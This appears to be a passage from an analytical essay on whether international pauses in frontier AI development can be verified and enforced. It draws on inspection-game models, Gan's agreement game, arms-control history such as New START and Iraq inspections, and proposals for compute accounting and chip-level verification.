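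Rendall and colleagues give reasons to expect a larger group. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 programmes in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks). Several belonged to actors that dismissed safety concerns. They also expect better algorithms to eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

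Few of the 72 programmes with this aim could have paid for a frontier training run. But if many later can, each must be much less likely to be reckless for the overall risk to stay low. To keep the chance of at least one reckless actor below 10 percent, each of three independent actors must have no more than a 3.5 percent chance of being reckless. The limit falls to 1 percent with ten actors and 0.15 percent with 72. Inspectors would also have to watch many more places, including small, previously unknown organisations.

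New competitors may also make existing ones less careful. In Gan's model, a laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much arriving earlier helps a laboratory win the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. This threshold rises with N because each laboratory counts only one Nth of the hazard it adds, and because each extra rival is another from which it can take some chance of winning the prize.

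| Laboratories | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Compute used for capability research | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 percentage points | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 percentage points | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 percentage points | 95% | 81% |

Gan holds the total hazard at a given speed constant in this comparison, so the probability rises only because the laboratories race harder. If each new laboratory instead adds its own hazard, laboratories may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, from one laboratory to five.

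Openness could relieve competitive pressure, but it might also make it harder to prevent a loss of control that any actor could cause. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model all would slow to the pace that served their joint interest. But the findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, and could help many new actors reach the frontier.

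Whether a protocol needs everyone depends largely on how long it has to last. A pause of a year or two probably needs only the few actors near the frontier, and waiting for small countries to join would waste time. During a halt lasting decades, falling costs could let more actors do the restricted work, so universal adoption could become partial without anyone leaving. A protocol can prepare for this by applying to anyone with enough compute or capability, rather than to a fixed list of names. The test-ban negotiators chose states that had nuclear reactors in the 1990s, and that list doesn't update automatically.

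The actors at the frontier could also try to make later entrants less dangerous. Some writers whom Rendall and colleagues review recommend developing kinds of AI that favour defence over attack. If one actor could build a defence that protected everyone, safety would depend more on the best effort than on the weakest, and a few reckless newcomers could no longer decide the outcome. Rendall and colleagues say more research is needed on whether anyone can shift the balance this way. Until somebody shows it can be done, a long halt has to keep dangerous capability out of reach of nearly everyone, which becomes harder as the cost of reaching it falls.

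## How much checking deters cheating, and for how long

A protocol with all the members it needs can still fail if one of them cheats. Inspectors discourage cheating, but they can't watch every data centre all the time, and members will pay only so much for them. To apply the compliance test, an analyst has to work out how likely inspectors must be to catch a cheat, how soon, and whether members would pay for that much inspection. The actors in this section are states. As before, the numbers from models and worked examples are illustrations, not forecasts.

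### Inspection games

Game theorists first studied arms control inspections seriously in the early 1960s, when the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on them. *Compliance Quantified* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996) combined this theory with statistics. An inspection game has an inspector with limited resources and a party that may gain by breaking the rules. Unlike a factory's quality controller, the inspector faces an opponent who chooses when and where to cheat. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces the other party to comply.

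*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) starts with the example of Munich's public transport. A passenger without a ticket saves the fare but pays a fine if inspected, so buying a ticket is cheaper on average if the chance of an inspection is greater than the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, inspectors would have to check just over one passenger in twenty. Munich's treasurer complained in 1997 that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors, but if inspections deterred everyone, there would be no fines to collect.

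The same reasoning applies to treaties. Suppose a state gains d by cheating undetected and loses b if inspectors catch it, both compared with complying. It does better by complying if the chance of detection exceeds d/(b + d). In the two-actor prisoner's dilemma, an unanswered breakout raises a state's payoff from 2.5 to 3.2, so d is 0.7. If the other state finds out and restarts the race, the cheating state gets 1.0, so b is 1.5. The required chance of detection is 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. In the stag hunt version, a breakout yields only 2.2 even if nobody detects it, so deterrence requires no inspections.

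The amount of inspection needed to deter a state depends on how tempted it is to cheat, so one level can't suit every state. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, recall that administrators at the International Atomic Energy Agency still tried to set a common level. The statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they were looking for "a technical solution of a political problem". In its safeguards glossary, the agency calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

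The IAEA bases how quickly it must detect a breach, and so how often it inspects, on roughly how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into parts for a bomb. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

In one of Avenhaus and Krieger's examples, frequent visits matter more than unpredictable timing. An inspector carries out a thorough check at the end of each year and can make one extra visit, at the end of the first, second or third quarter. Without the extra visit, a state that starts cheating in January can go undetected for twelve months. If the extra visit is always at mid-year, the state can cheat for up to six months. If the inspector instead chooses among the three dates at random, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, the state can expect at most five and a half months, whenever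 it starts. These probabilities are optimal however tempted the state is to cheat, which helps because inspectors can only guess how tempted it is.

If a treaty fixes the number of inspections, a state that can count them may also wait to cheat until none are left. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes an early model of this problem, in which an inspector spreads a few inspections over a larger number of periods. The paper explains that if the inspector can commit in advance to a random plan, the other party complies for as long as inspections remain.

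### An agreement with monitoring

These games usually take the inspector's budget as given. In Gan's agreement game, the two states have to agree on it themselves. The game covers the decisions at a single review date during a pause:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring for both states. If the follower refuses, they race.
2. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance.
3. Each secretly chooses whether to keep pausing or to advance.
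4. If only one advances, inspectors may find out. Their findings are always true and public, and arrive at random at an average rate of m per month.
5. If a finding arrives within the response window, the state that complied can restart its programme or keep waiting. Restarting returns both states to the race, while waiting lets the breakout succeed.

The fifth step is easy to neglect. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection probably won't deter a state unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He considered four kinds: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go further. Iklé posed the problem as a question in a 1961 article, which Roberts (2001) took up again in *Revisiting Fred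 Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

Gan proposes to deter cheating through restoration, in which the injured state starts racing again and the cheat ends up where it would have been without an agreement. This threat deters only if the injured state would carry it out, so its payoff from racing, R, must be greater than its payoff from waiting, S. In the example, restarting recovers half of the control over the technology, worth 1.2 after allowing for the chance of a catastrophe. Subtracting 0.6 for extra development and 0.2 for extra danger to everything else the state values leaves a gain of 0.4, the difference between R (1.0) and S (0.6).

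If a mutual race carried a catastrophe risk above 53 percent instead of 40 percent, all else equal, the injured state would rather wait than restart the race. A cheat that knew this could ignore the inspectors, however good they were. The members would then need another penalty, such as cutting off the cheat's supply of chips. If this penalty left the cheat's lead intact, it would have to be worth more than 0.7 to deter a breakout, even if detection were certain. If the injured state would restart the race, an added penalty of any size can help. One worth 1.5 would lower the required chance of detection from 32 to 19 percent.

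### Enough to deter, but not too much to pay

If a state cheats while the other complies, the chance that inspectors find nothing within a response window of w months is e^(−mw). The cheat then gets T, and otherwise it gets R. Complying is at least as good if

C ≥ e^(−mw)T + (1 − e^(−mw))R.

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives the lower limit on monitoring:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

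The quantity ξ measures how tempting a breakout is. Halving the response window doubles the monitoring needed, because inspectors must have the same chance of catching the cheat in half the time. The cost of monitoring doesn't appear in this limit because both states have already paid it.

The cost does affect whether they join. If each unit of m costs a state η, membership is worth C − ηm, and refusing is worth R. Both states therefore accept only if

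m ≤ (C − R)/η.

When the states differ, the one that needs more monitoring to deter it sets the lower limit, and the one that will pay for less monitoring sets the upper limit. An agreement is possible if the lower limit doesn't exceed the upper one.

With payoffs of 2.5, 3.2, 1.0 and 0.6, ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Gan gives both states a twelve-month window at the start of the pause, so deterrence requires an m of 0.0319. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout, but they have a 32 percent chance of discovering it within twelve, which is the threshold from the simpler game. Gan sets η at 27, so monitoring reduces each state's payoff by 0.86 to 1.64, well above the 1.0 it would get from a race. The states would accept monitoring up to an m of 0.0556, at which inspectors would take 18 months on average to discover a breakout.

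Meeting both limits makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. A state that expects its rival to cheat still does better by cheating too, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium. *Racing to Ruin* similarly found that distrustful firms could race forever even with instant detection.

### Deterring a breakout and preventing one

A breakout with a 32 percent chance of being detected in time has a 68 percent chance of succeeding. Inspections at that level make cheating unprofitable, but they do little to stop a state that cheats anyway. To keep the chance of success at or below β, m has to be at least ln(1/β)/w. The table applies this formula to the twelve-month window. Each state gains 1.5 from cooperating, so it won't accept monitoring that reduces its payoff by more than that.

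| Chance that a breakout succeeds | Findings per month | Cost to each state | Would both states pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.032 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 50% | 0.058 | 1.56 | No |
| 25% | 0.116 | 3.12 | No |
| 10% | 0.192 | 5.18 | No |

With Gan's cost figures, the states won't pay for enough inspections to stop even half of breakouts. They would pay for enough to cut a breakout's chance of success to 10 percent only if monitoring cost less than a third as much.

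The 68 percent figure matters because a government may not calculate as the model assumes. It may overestimate its chance of escaping detection, or want control of the technology more than its rivals realise, and so attempt a breakout when the model predicts that none would. If there is a 10 percent chance that a member is impossible to deter, the chance of a successful breakout is about 7 percent with monitoring that only just deters a normal state, and 1 percent with the strictest monitoring in the table. An agreement can therefore pass the compliance test on the best available estimates and still fail the sufficiency test, particularly if one successful breakout could lead to a global catastrophe.

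### Why the response window shrinks

During a pause, both states stop trying to make their AI more capable, so the gap between them stays the same. But they keep acquiring chips, and in Gan's calibration compute doubles every six months. A follower that cheats late in the pause has more compute than one that cheats early, so it reaches the leader's level sooner. If the leader can restart immediately, its response window equals the follower's catch-up time, calculated with the formula for a halted leader.

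| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings per month needed | Payoff after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, the states could still deter a breakout, but each would get only 0.70 from the agreement, less than the 1.0 from racing. The two limits on monitoring meet when the window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.9 months, long. The window shrinks to that length at month 18.9, the last review date at which the agreement can hold. Plan A, a proposed five-year pause between the United States and China, would have to last more than three times as long as that.

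The last possible date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and on how long the injured state needs to restart, because a slow restart uses up part of the window.

| Cost of monitoring | Immediate restart | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Month 31.8 | Month 30.6 | Month 25.4 |
| Baseline | Month 18.9 | Month 14.8 | Month 10.9 |
| Double | Never | Never | Never |

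If monitoring cost twice as much, it would already be too expensive on the first day, because each state would spend 1.72 on deterring cheating and gain only 1.5 from cooperation.

The date of 31.8 months instead comes from the pause's scheduled end. Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months, and from month 31.8 a cheat no longer has time to catch up before the leader restarts. A shorter pause could rely on the same protection at the baseline cost. If the pause were due to end after about 26 months, less than 6.9 months would remain once the window had shrunk to 6.9 months. But a late cheat could still narrow the gap, which Gan's payoffs don't cover.

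Inspectors who keep using the same standard can also miss the change. Suppose a treaty requires them to find any breach within a year. A follower that starts cheating at month 12 catches up with the leader 8.6 months later. Inspectors who discover the cheating after ten months have met the standard but are too late to protect the leader's position.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar problem. President Obama told NPR (2015) that Iran could then break out in two or three months, and that the deal would extend this to at least a year for well over a decade. But he said that by years 13 to 15 Iran might have advanced centrifuges, and its breakout time would have "shrunk almost down to zero". He argued that the United States would by then know far more about Iran's programme and still have every option it had in 2015. The United States left the deal after three years, so nobody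 found out whether that would have been enough.

The chips in Gan's model accumulate from the first day, unlike Iran's centrifuges. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the last date would move from month 18.9 to month 10.9. If compute didn't grow at all, the window wouldn't shrink. Members could therefore prolong a pause by limiting new chips as well as research, but they would have to give up some ordinary uses of AI.

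### Longer life through safety research

Members can also prolong the agreement by making it more valuable. Gan considers a treaty that requires the follower, which otherwise learns about safety half as fast as the leader, to do as much safety research. In the calibration, this reduces the chance of a catastrophe during and after a joint 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same reduction to the game lowers the risk under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises each state's payoff from 2.5 to 2.6.

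This small increase affects both limits, because each state has less to gain from a breakout and is willing to pay more to prevent one. The agreement can then survive with a window of 5.4 months instead of 6.9, so it lasts until month 25.5. It would still outlast the original agreement if verifying the research raised the cost of monitoring by less than 27 percent.

The requirement strengthens the agreement because a follower that cheats loses the benefits of the leader's safety research. If the leader published that research, the follower could use it even in a breakout. Publishing might still make the world safer, but it would strengthen the agreement less.

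### Rivals who are more alike

The response window is shorter when the follower relies less on diffusion. In the next table, the lead is still six months, but the follower has more research capacity of its own.

| Follower's initial progress from diffusion | Response window at the start | Last possible date |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months | Month 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 months | Month 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 months | Month 2.5 |
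| None, with half the leader's compute | 6.0 months | Never |
| None, with equal compute | 4.4 months | Never |

The follower in the bottom row takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter as the one in the top row. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement with the equal-compute follower could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

When the two states are also equal in capability, the leader's catch-up margin disappears, so any secret advance puts the cheat ahead immediately. How long an agreement can last then depends on how large a lead the cheat needs before its rival can no longer respond effectively, which neither state can measure before a breakout happens. Gan expresses this lead in months of progress at full speed. If a six-month lead is decisive, no agreement is possible at the baseline cost. If the decisive lead is twelve months, the agreement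 can last until month 12.4, and if it is eighteen, until month 22.8.

The agreement can also last longer if the follower expects a larger share of control. If the leader would get 55 percent instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat, so the agreement can last only until month 10.8. If the leader would get 60 percent, it can last only until month 2.9. If the follower would get 55 percent, it can last until month 25.7. A leader that wants a long pause may therefore have to offer the follower a larger share of the benefits than the follower's current position would suggest.

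### Too dangerous to restart

Gan's calibration puts the risk of catastrophe at 2.3 percent for a joint 36-month pause and 80 percent for a race that starts immediately, compared with 10 and 40 percent in the game. With Gan's risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to a breakout, so the threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower.

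Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous. After 6.1 months, the leader would be willing to restart, so the threat of a race can hold the agreement together. The agreement then lasts only until month 10.4, because the response window keeps shrinking. Something else has to protect it for the first six months. Trade penalties or a chip embargo might do so if the members prepared them before the pause began.

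Lower danger doesn't solve the problem either. Gan also models a case where developing AI at full speed carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent. The threat to restart is then credible from the first day, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. In this model, the danger has to be great enough to make a pause worthwhile, but not so great that nobody would respond to a breach. If governments delay an agreement until they are very frightened, their threat to restart may no longer be credible.

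### False alarms

In Gan's game, inspectors never accuse an innocent state. Real inspectors might mistake a large scientific computation for AI training, or misread a rise in electricity use. The possibility of false alarms undermines compliance even before anyone responds to one. If every member complies, an inspector can avoid false alarms by not inspecting, but then cheating becomes profitable. Avenhaus shows that when an inspector is free to skip inspections and false alarms are possible, full compliance is not an equilibrium, so a state will cheat some of the time.

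The remedy is for the inspector to commit to an inspection plan and announce it in advance. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter by Avenhaus and Canty, uses this approach to analyse deterrence. The states in Gan's model do something similar by paying for the monitoring before they decide whether to cheat.

False alarms still reduce the value of complying. Suppose that there is some chance during the period that a false finding ends the pause and restarts the race. Each state's expected gain from cooperating falls in proportion, so it is more tempted to cheat and less willing to pay for inspections. With Gan's payoffs and the baseline cost, the results are severe:

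| Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detection needed | Shortest workable window | Last possible date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32% | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| 5% | 35% | 8.2 months | Between months 13 and 14 |
| 10% | 39% | 9.8 months | Between months 7 and 8 |
| 20% | 45% | 13.6 months | Never |

Members could investigate a finding before they act on it, but this would use up part of the response window. A one-month investigation brings the last date forward to month 14.8. Even a two-month investigation is worthwhile if it removes a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, but two months is too long if the chance is 5 percent. As the window shrinks, each month of investigation uses a larger share of it, so accurate inspections become more important.

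### A third member

Adding a third state changes the payoffs as well as the number of places to inspect. Suppose three equal states would share control equally, and the game's catastrophe risks for a joint pause, a lone breakout and a race stay the same. With Gan's other inputs, each state gets 1.9 from the pause, 3.2 from a breakout and 0.6 from a race. Deterrence now requires a 50 percent chance of detection. At the baseline cost, the agreement needs a window of at least 14.4 months, so it can't start with a 12-month window.

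The threat to restart is also weaker. A state that keeps waiting after a breakout gets 0.6, the same as it would get in the race. If a third racer added any danger, waiting would be better. This comparison assumes that the two injured states act together. If one of them could contain the cheat by restarting alone, each might leave it to the other, and the cheat could escape punishment even though everyone knew what it had done.

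A third state might improve monitoring by sharing its intelligence, which would lower the other states' monitoring costs. It would help most if it could penalise a state that cheated without joining the race itself, for instance by refusing to supply chipmaking equipment.

### What the dates depend on

Gan writes that the values assigned to survival and to control of the technology are not based on evidence. The results depend heavily on them. If control were worth 8 instead of 4, the required chance of detection would rise from 32 to 50 percent, and the last date would fall to about month 11. If control were worth 2, a state would gain no more from a breakout than from mutual restraint, so the states would need no deterrence. The length of the period in which AI automates its own development matters much less, since doubling it from 18 to 36 months moves the last date only from month 18.9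 to 19.1.

A more basic assumption is that a follower gains a decisive advantage when it overtakes the paused leader. In the calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day and meets no response for 36 months does overtake the leader, but then slows down because it has nobody ahead to learn from. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the capability scale first, at month 39.6. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use its AI for a military attack or sabotage before the leader recovers. If only the final result mattered, cheating would threaten the leader much less than it does in the game.

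Other assumptions make the agreement look stronger than it would be. Gan assumes that a cheat returns to the race payoff of 1.0 whenever it is caught, even on the last day of the window, but a cheat caught late would probably keep some of its advantage. If the average payoff after being caught were 1.6, the required chance of detection would rise to 44 percent. Gan also fixes the leader's window at twelve months in the main example. If the leader's growing compute shortened its own breakout in the same way as the follower's, the last date could fall to month 12.4.

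The game covers one review date at a time and doesn't model renewal. Gan suggests that repeated renewal could make cooperation easier, because a state that cheats today would also lose the benefits of future agreements. But that incentive would weaken as the agreement aged. Members that expected their response window to become too short would have little future cooperation to lose, unless they also expected cheaper monitoring or slower growth in compute.

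Renegotiation could also weaken deterrence, because after a breach both states might prefer a new pause to a race. Barrett warned of a similar problem in environmental treaties. A state that expected its rival to forgive it would risk little by cheating. Members could reduce this temptation by agreeing in advance that a state that cheats must surrender whatever it gained, and perhaps some of its chips, before any new pause begins.

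## Which checks rivals can accept

The models so far include only the money that inspections cost a protocol's members, but inspections can also reveal members' secrets. An inspector who looks closely enough to confirm that a data centre isn't training a banned model may learn how its owner trains the permitted ones. A member might refuse that check however cheap it was. The historical cases below involve states, while the proposals for AI involve both companies and states. The numbers in the worked examples are again illustrations, not forecasts.

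### Transparency against security

Two rivals that build up their forces at the same rate both spend money without gaining strength relative to each other. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why states so seldom agree to avoid this expense. They object to the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, because a state can always prove it is complying by giving the other side enough access to its territory. But that access also reveals other information. For example, an inspection that confirms a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base.

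In their model, one state may arm in secret while a second monitors it and can respond by attacking or by building up its own forces. A deal has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that monitoring catches cheating often enough to deter it. Let τ be the chance that monitoring exposes cheating in a given period, λ the chance that a period of secret arming succeeds, k its cost, and δ the weight a state gives to the next period. If a state would get W once armed and P if punished, and the deal saves the two states a total of S, the state complies when

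δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − P) − k.

The left side is the reward a cheat expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

The security requirement limits how much monitoring can reveal. The monitoring state could use what its inspectors have learned to win a conflict, and the inspected state could expel them and start arming. The deal must be worth at least as much to the two states together as the sum of what each could get by taking these actions. An agreement with inspections is therefore possible only if the least monitoring that satisfies the first requirement is no more than the most that the security requirement allows.

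Suppose the whole dispute is worth 10 and each state values the next period at 90 percent of the present one. A conflict would give the monitor 5 and the other state 3, but the other state would get 8 once armed. Trying to arm reduces its payoff by 0.1 a period and succeeds 30 percent of the time. The monitor's spies and satellites catch cheating 40 percent of the time, and inspections can raise that figure. Each extra 10 percentage points of detection also shifts some of the conflict payoff to the monitor.

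| Payoff shifted per 10 points of detection | Least detection that deters cheating | Most detection the deal can survive | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.1 | 61% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 69% | 71% | Barely |
| 0.3 | 86% | 60% | No |

Leaked secrets reduce how much monitoring rivals can accept. They also increase how much is required, because they improve the monitor's prospects in a conflict. The monitor then demands a larger share of the benefits, which leaves less to reward the other side for complying.

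Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections reveal only whether a side is complying, as in the top row, a deal is always possible, no matter how tempting cheating is or how slow the response. They treat inspectors' budgets as negligible compared with the cost of arming, whereas Gan's agreement failed once the response window became too short, because monitoring had become too expensive. AI agreements may be limited both by what inspections reveal beyond compliance and by the cost of monitoring.

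Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors until the United States invaded in 2003. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived in them. The agency that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. The CIA was trying to help his opponents overthrow him and had placed people in the inspection teams. In captured recordings, his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons.

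Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and were nearly impossible to hide, so spies and newspapers were enough to check the limits. Limits on land and air forces would have needed inspections, and Britain feared that these would expose how low its stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

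Coe and Vaynman study three settings, including the Cold War, whose arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. But they chose these settings themselves, and nobody can know whether Saddam would have accepted full inspections from a government that wasn't trying to remove him. The Iraqi case is still a warning for any AI protocol, because a state that refuses an inspection may be hiding a breach or something else.

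### What Washington and Moscow let each other see

In 1951 the CIA reported that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but expose more American secrets. The first agreements avoided inspections altogether. Negotiations on a freeze failed in 1964, while the similar SALT I talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, which could by then count missile silos reliably. The two countries also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately conceal weapons from them.

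Satellites were not enough to verify the elimination of intermediate-range missiles under the 1987 INF Treaty, because mobile launchers could move at night. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but later concluded that it couldn't accept them itself because they would have exposed stealth technology and industrial processes to Soviet spies. The treaty succeeded with much narrower access. At one missile factory, American monitors used a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

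A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the two governments disagreed about how to measure an explosion's yield. The Soviet Union preferred seismometers, which record the shock from far away. The United States preferred a cable buried near the bomb, which the expanding shock wave crushes at a rate that depends on the yield. The cable was more intrusive because its signal might contain clues to the bomb's design. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure one explosion at its test site with their own equipment, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. In 1990, a new protocol provided for both methods and for devices to keep the cable from recording design secrets, and the treaty took effect.

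START, signed in 1991, and its successor New START combined satellites with exchanges of data and inspections of declared sites.

| | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1994–2009 | 2011–2026 |
| Limit on missiles and bombers | 1,600 | 700 deployed |
| Limit on warheads | 6,000 | 1,550 deployed |
| Main annual inspection quotas for each side | 15 to check declared data, 10 to check warheads on missiles | 10 at bases with deployed weapons, 8 at other declared sites |
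| How warheads on missiles counted | A fixed number for each type of missile | The actual number on each missile |

New START allowed fewer inspections than START, but one visit to a base could check both the declared data and the warheads. It also covered fewer sites, about 35 in Russia compared with START's 70 across the former Soviet Union. The host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile at the base carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to examine. The host then opened the missile's nose but could keep covers over the warheads, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

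A few random checks can deter cheating on a large arsenal. Suppose a tenth of a country's missiles carried more warheads than it had declared. One random check would have a 10 percent chance of finding a violation, four checks 34 percent, and ten checks 65 percent. With Gan's payoffs, deterrence requires a 32 percent chance of detection, so four checks would be enough.

American and Russian inspectors carried out 328 inspections under New START, and the two governments exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process a year after it invaded Ukraine. When the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, neither country had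 inspected the other under it for almost six years. Each could still count the other's silos by satellite, but not the warheads inside a missile.

### Counting chips and computing

AI has some of the features that made aircraft harder to limit than battleships. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that civilian uses complicate arms control. If military and civilian uses look alike, monitors need closer access to tell them apart. If a state also uses the technology in many other activities, closer access exposes more secrets. Cooperation is hardest when both are true, which is probably the case for AI. The same chips can train models for medicine or for weapons, and a data centre may hold the work of hundreds of customers.

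Chips are easier to monitor than their uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that states declare their data centres and let inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. States could start immediately. The count would reveal how much computing power a country has and where it is, which matters between countries that might go to war. It wouldn't reveal code or models, but it also wouldn't show what the chips were doing. Because it would also miss undeclared chips, Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres later.

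A chip could also report its own location by exchanging signals with servers in known places. The delay would limit how far the chip could be from each server. This requires no visits and may reveal only the general area. Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built optional software of this kind for its customers. A rival government would need much stronger protection against tampering before it could trust such voluntary reports.

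Inspectors could check what declared chips are doing if the data centre kept a register of every job, including the training records of its models. They would rerun a sample of the jobs to confirm the records, and the owner would have to show that too few chip-hours were left over for a banned training run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

Inspectors may need very accurate accounts of chip use. By the figures behind MIRI's proposed treaty, 10,000 H100 chips could reach its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. Inspectors would have to account for 96 percent of the chip-hours to rule out a violation in one month, and 99.7 percent to rule out a run spread over a year. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, they would need to account for only 68 percent over the year. A higher limit is therefore easier to verify but permits more dangerous work, so the choice of limit affects both the sufficiency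 test and the compliance test.

Rerunning a job also exposes the code and data to whoever reruns it. Scher and Thiergart propose using a data centre that every party trusts not to leak, which they call "a tall order". Power readings would reveal less, but they think it would be hard to use them alone to classify a job that a determined state wanted to disguise.

One of Scher and Thiergart's more promising ideas would simplify inspections by restricting the connections between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. Training a large model across many groups requires them to constantly exchange huge amounts of data, whereas answering users' questions in text requires them to exchange little. Inspectors would need to examine the equipment but not the code, and Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology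 would probably be enough. Like the sensor at the missile factory, the restriction separates banned work from permitted work without exposing the details of either. However, researchers would lose some legitimate uses of the machines.

States might also agree to test each other's models before release. Some Nvidia chips can already run a program in a protected area, which could let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test to the developer. This protection isn't yet secure enough against the most capable states, and how much even a secure test reveals depends on the questions it contains.

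### Six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines checks like these into six layers. It covers rules on work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. To verify compliance, inspectors must confirm that declared work follows the rules and that no undeclared work is taking place in known or hidden data centres.

| Layer | What it observes | What it could expose | What it could miss | Readiness |
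|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of each chip's work | Code, data and models, unless the analysis is confidential | Work on chips without secure features | Some features are common, but not secure enough yet |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The same | Work on machines without taps | Needs development and testing |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signals | The declared work, when inspectors rerun it | Differences too small to measure | Needs development and testing |
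| Whistleblower programmes | Anything staff know | Anything staff disclose | Projects whose staff stay silent | Ready |
| Staff interviews | Anything staff know | Technical knowledge beyond the questions | Lies that interviewers don't detect | Simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | Communications, computers and people | Whatever the agency finds | Uncertain | In use already |

Baker and colleagues think a fully developed version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. Nobody has built one, but several weak layers together may be enough. If the layers work independently, the chance that at least one catches a breach in time follows the same formula as the chance that at least one actor is reckless.

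| Overall chance of detection | Needed from each of six layers | Needed from each of three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 32%, enough to deter a breakout on Gan's payoffs | 6% | 12% |
| 90% | 32% | 54% |

The three layers that rely on people could therefore deter a normal state before any new hardware existed, even if each had only a one-in-eight chance of success. This calculation overstates their combined chance of success if the layers fail together. Whistleblowers, interviews and spies all depend on somebody being willing to talk, so fear of the government would weaken all three at once. The technical layers fail for different reasons, which is a good reason to develop them even if people turn out to be the better source of information.

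Human sources have exposed programmes that inspectors missed. Investigators discovered hidden parts of Iraq's nuclear programme and most of its biological programme only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. Such defections are unpredictable, so an agreement with a response window of a few months can't rely on them. Formal whistleblower programmes could make disclosures more frequent by offering staff protection and a private channel. Baker and colleagues recommend limiting disclosures to matters of compliance, which would help protect unrelated secrets.

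Scher and Thiergart are optimistic that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Coe and Vaynman's argument casts doubt on this, since rivals have usually refused close physical access. Both can be right if the sites contain few other secrets. A civilian data centre used only for a declared training run would be much easier to open to inspectors than one that also served an army. States that expect to want an agreement could therefore separate military from civilian computing now, which would make later inspections less dangerous to them.

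### Chips that enforce the rules

The most ambitious technical proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A secure processor beside the AI chip compares the contents of the chip's memory with the declared job and can control which other chips it connects to. A sealed enclosure destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

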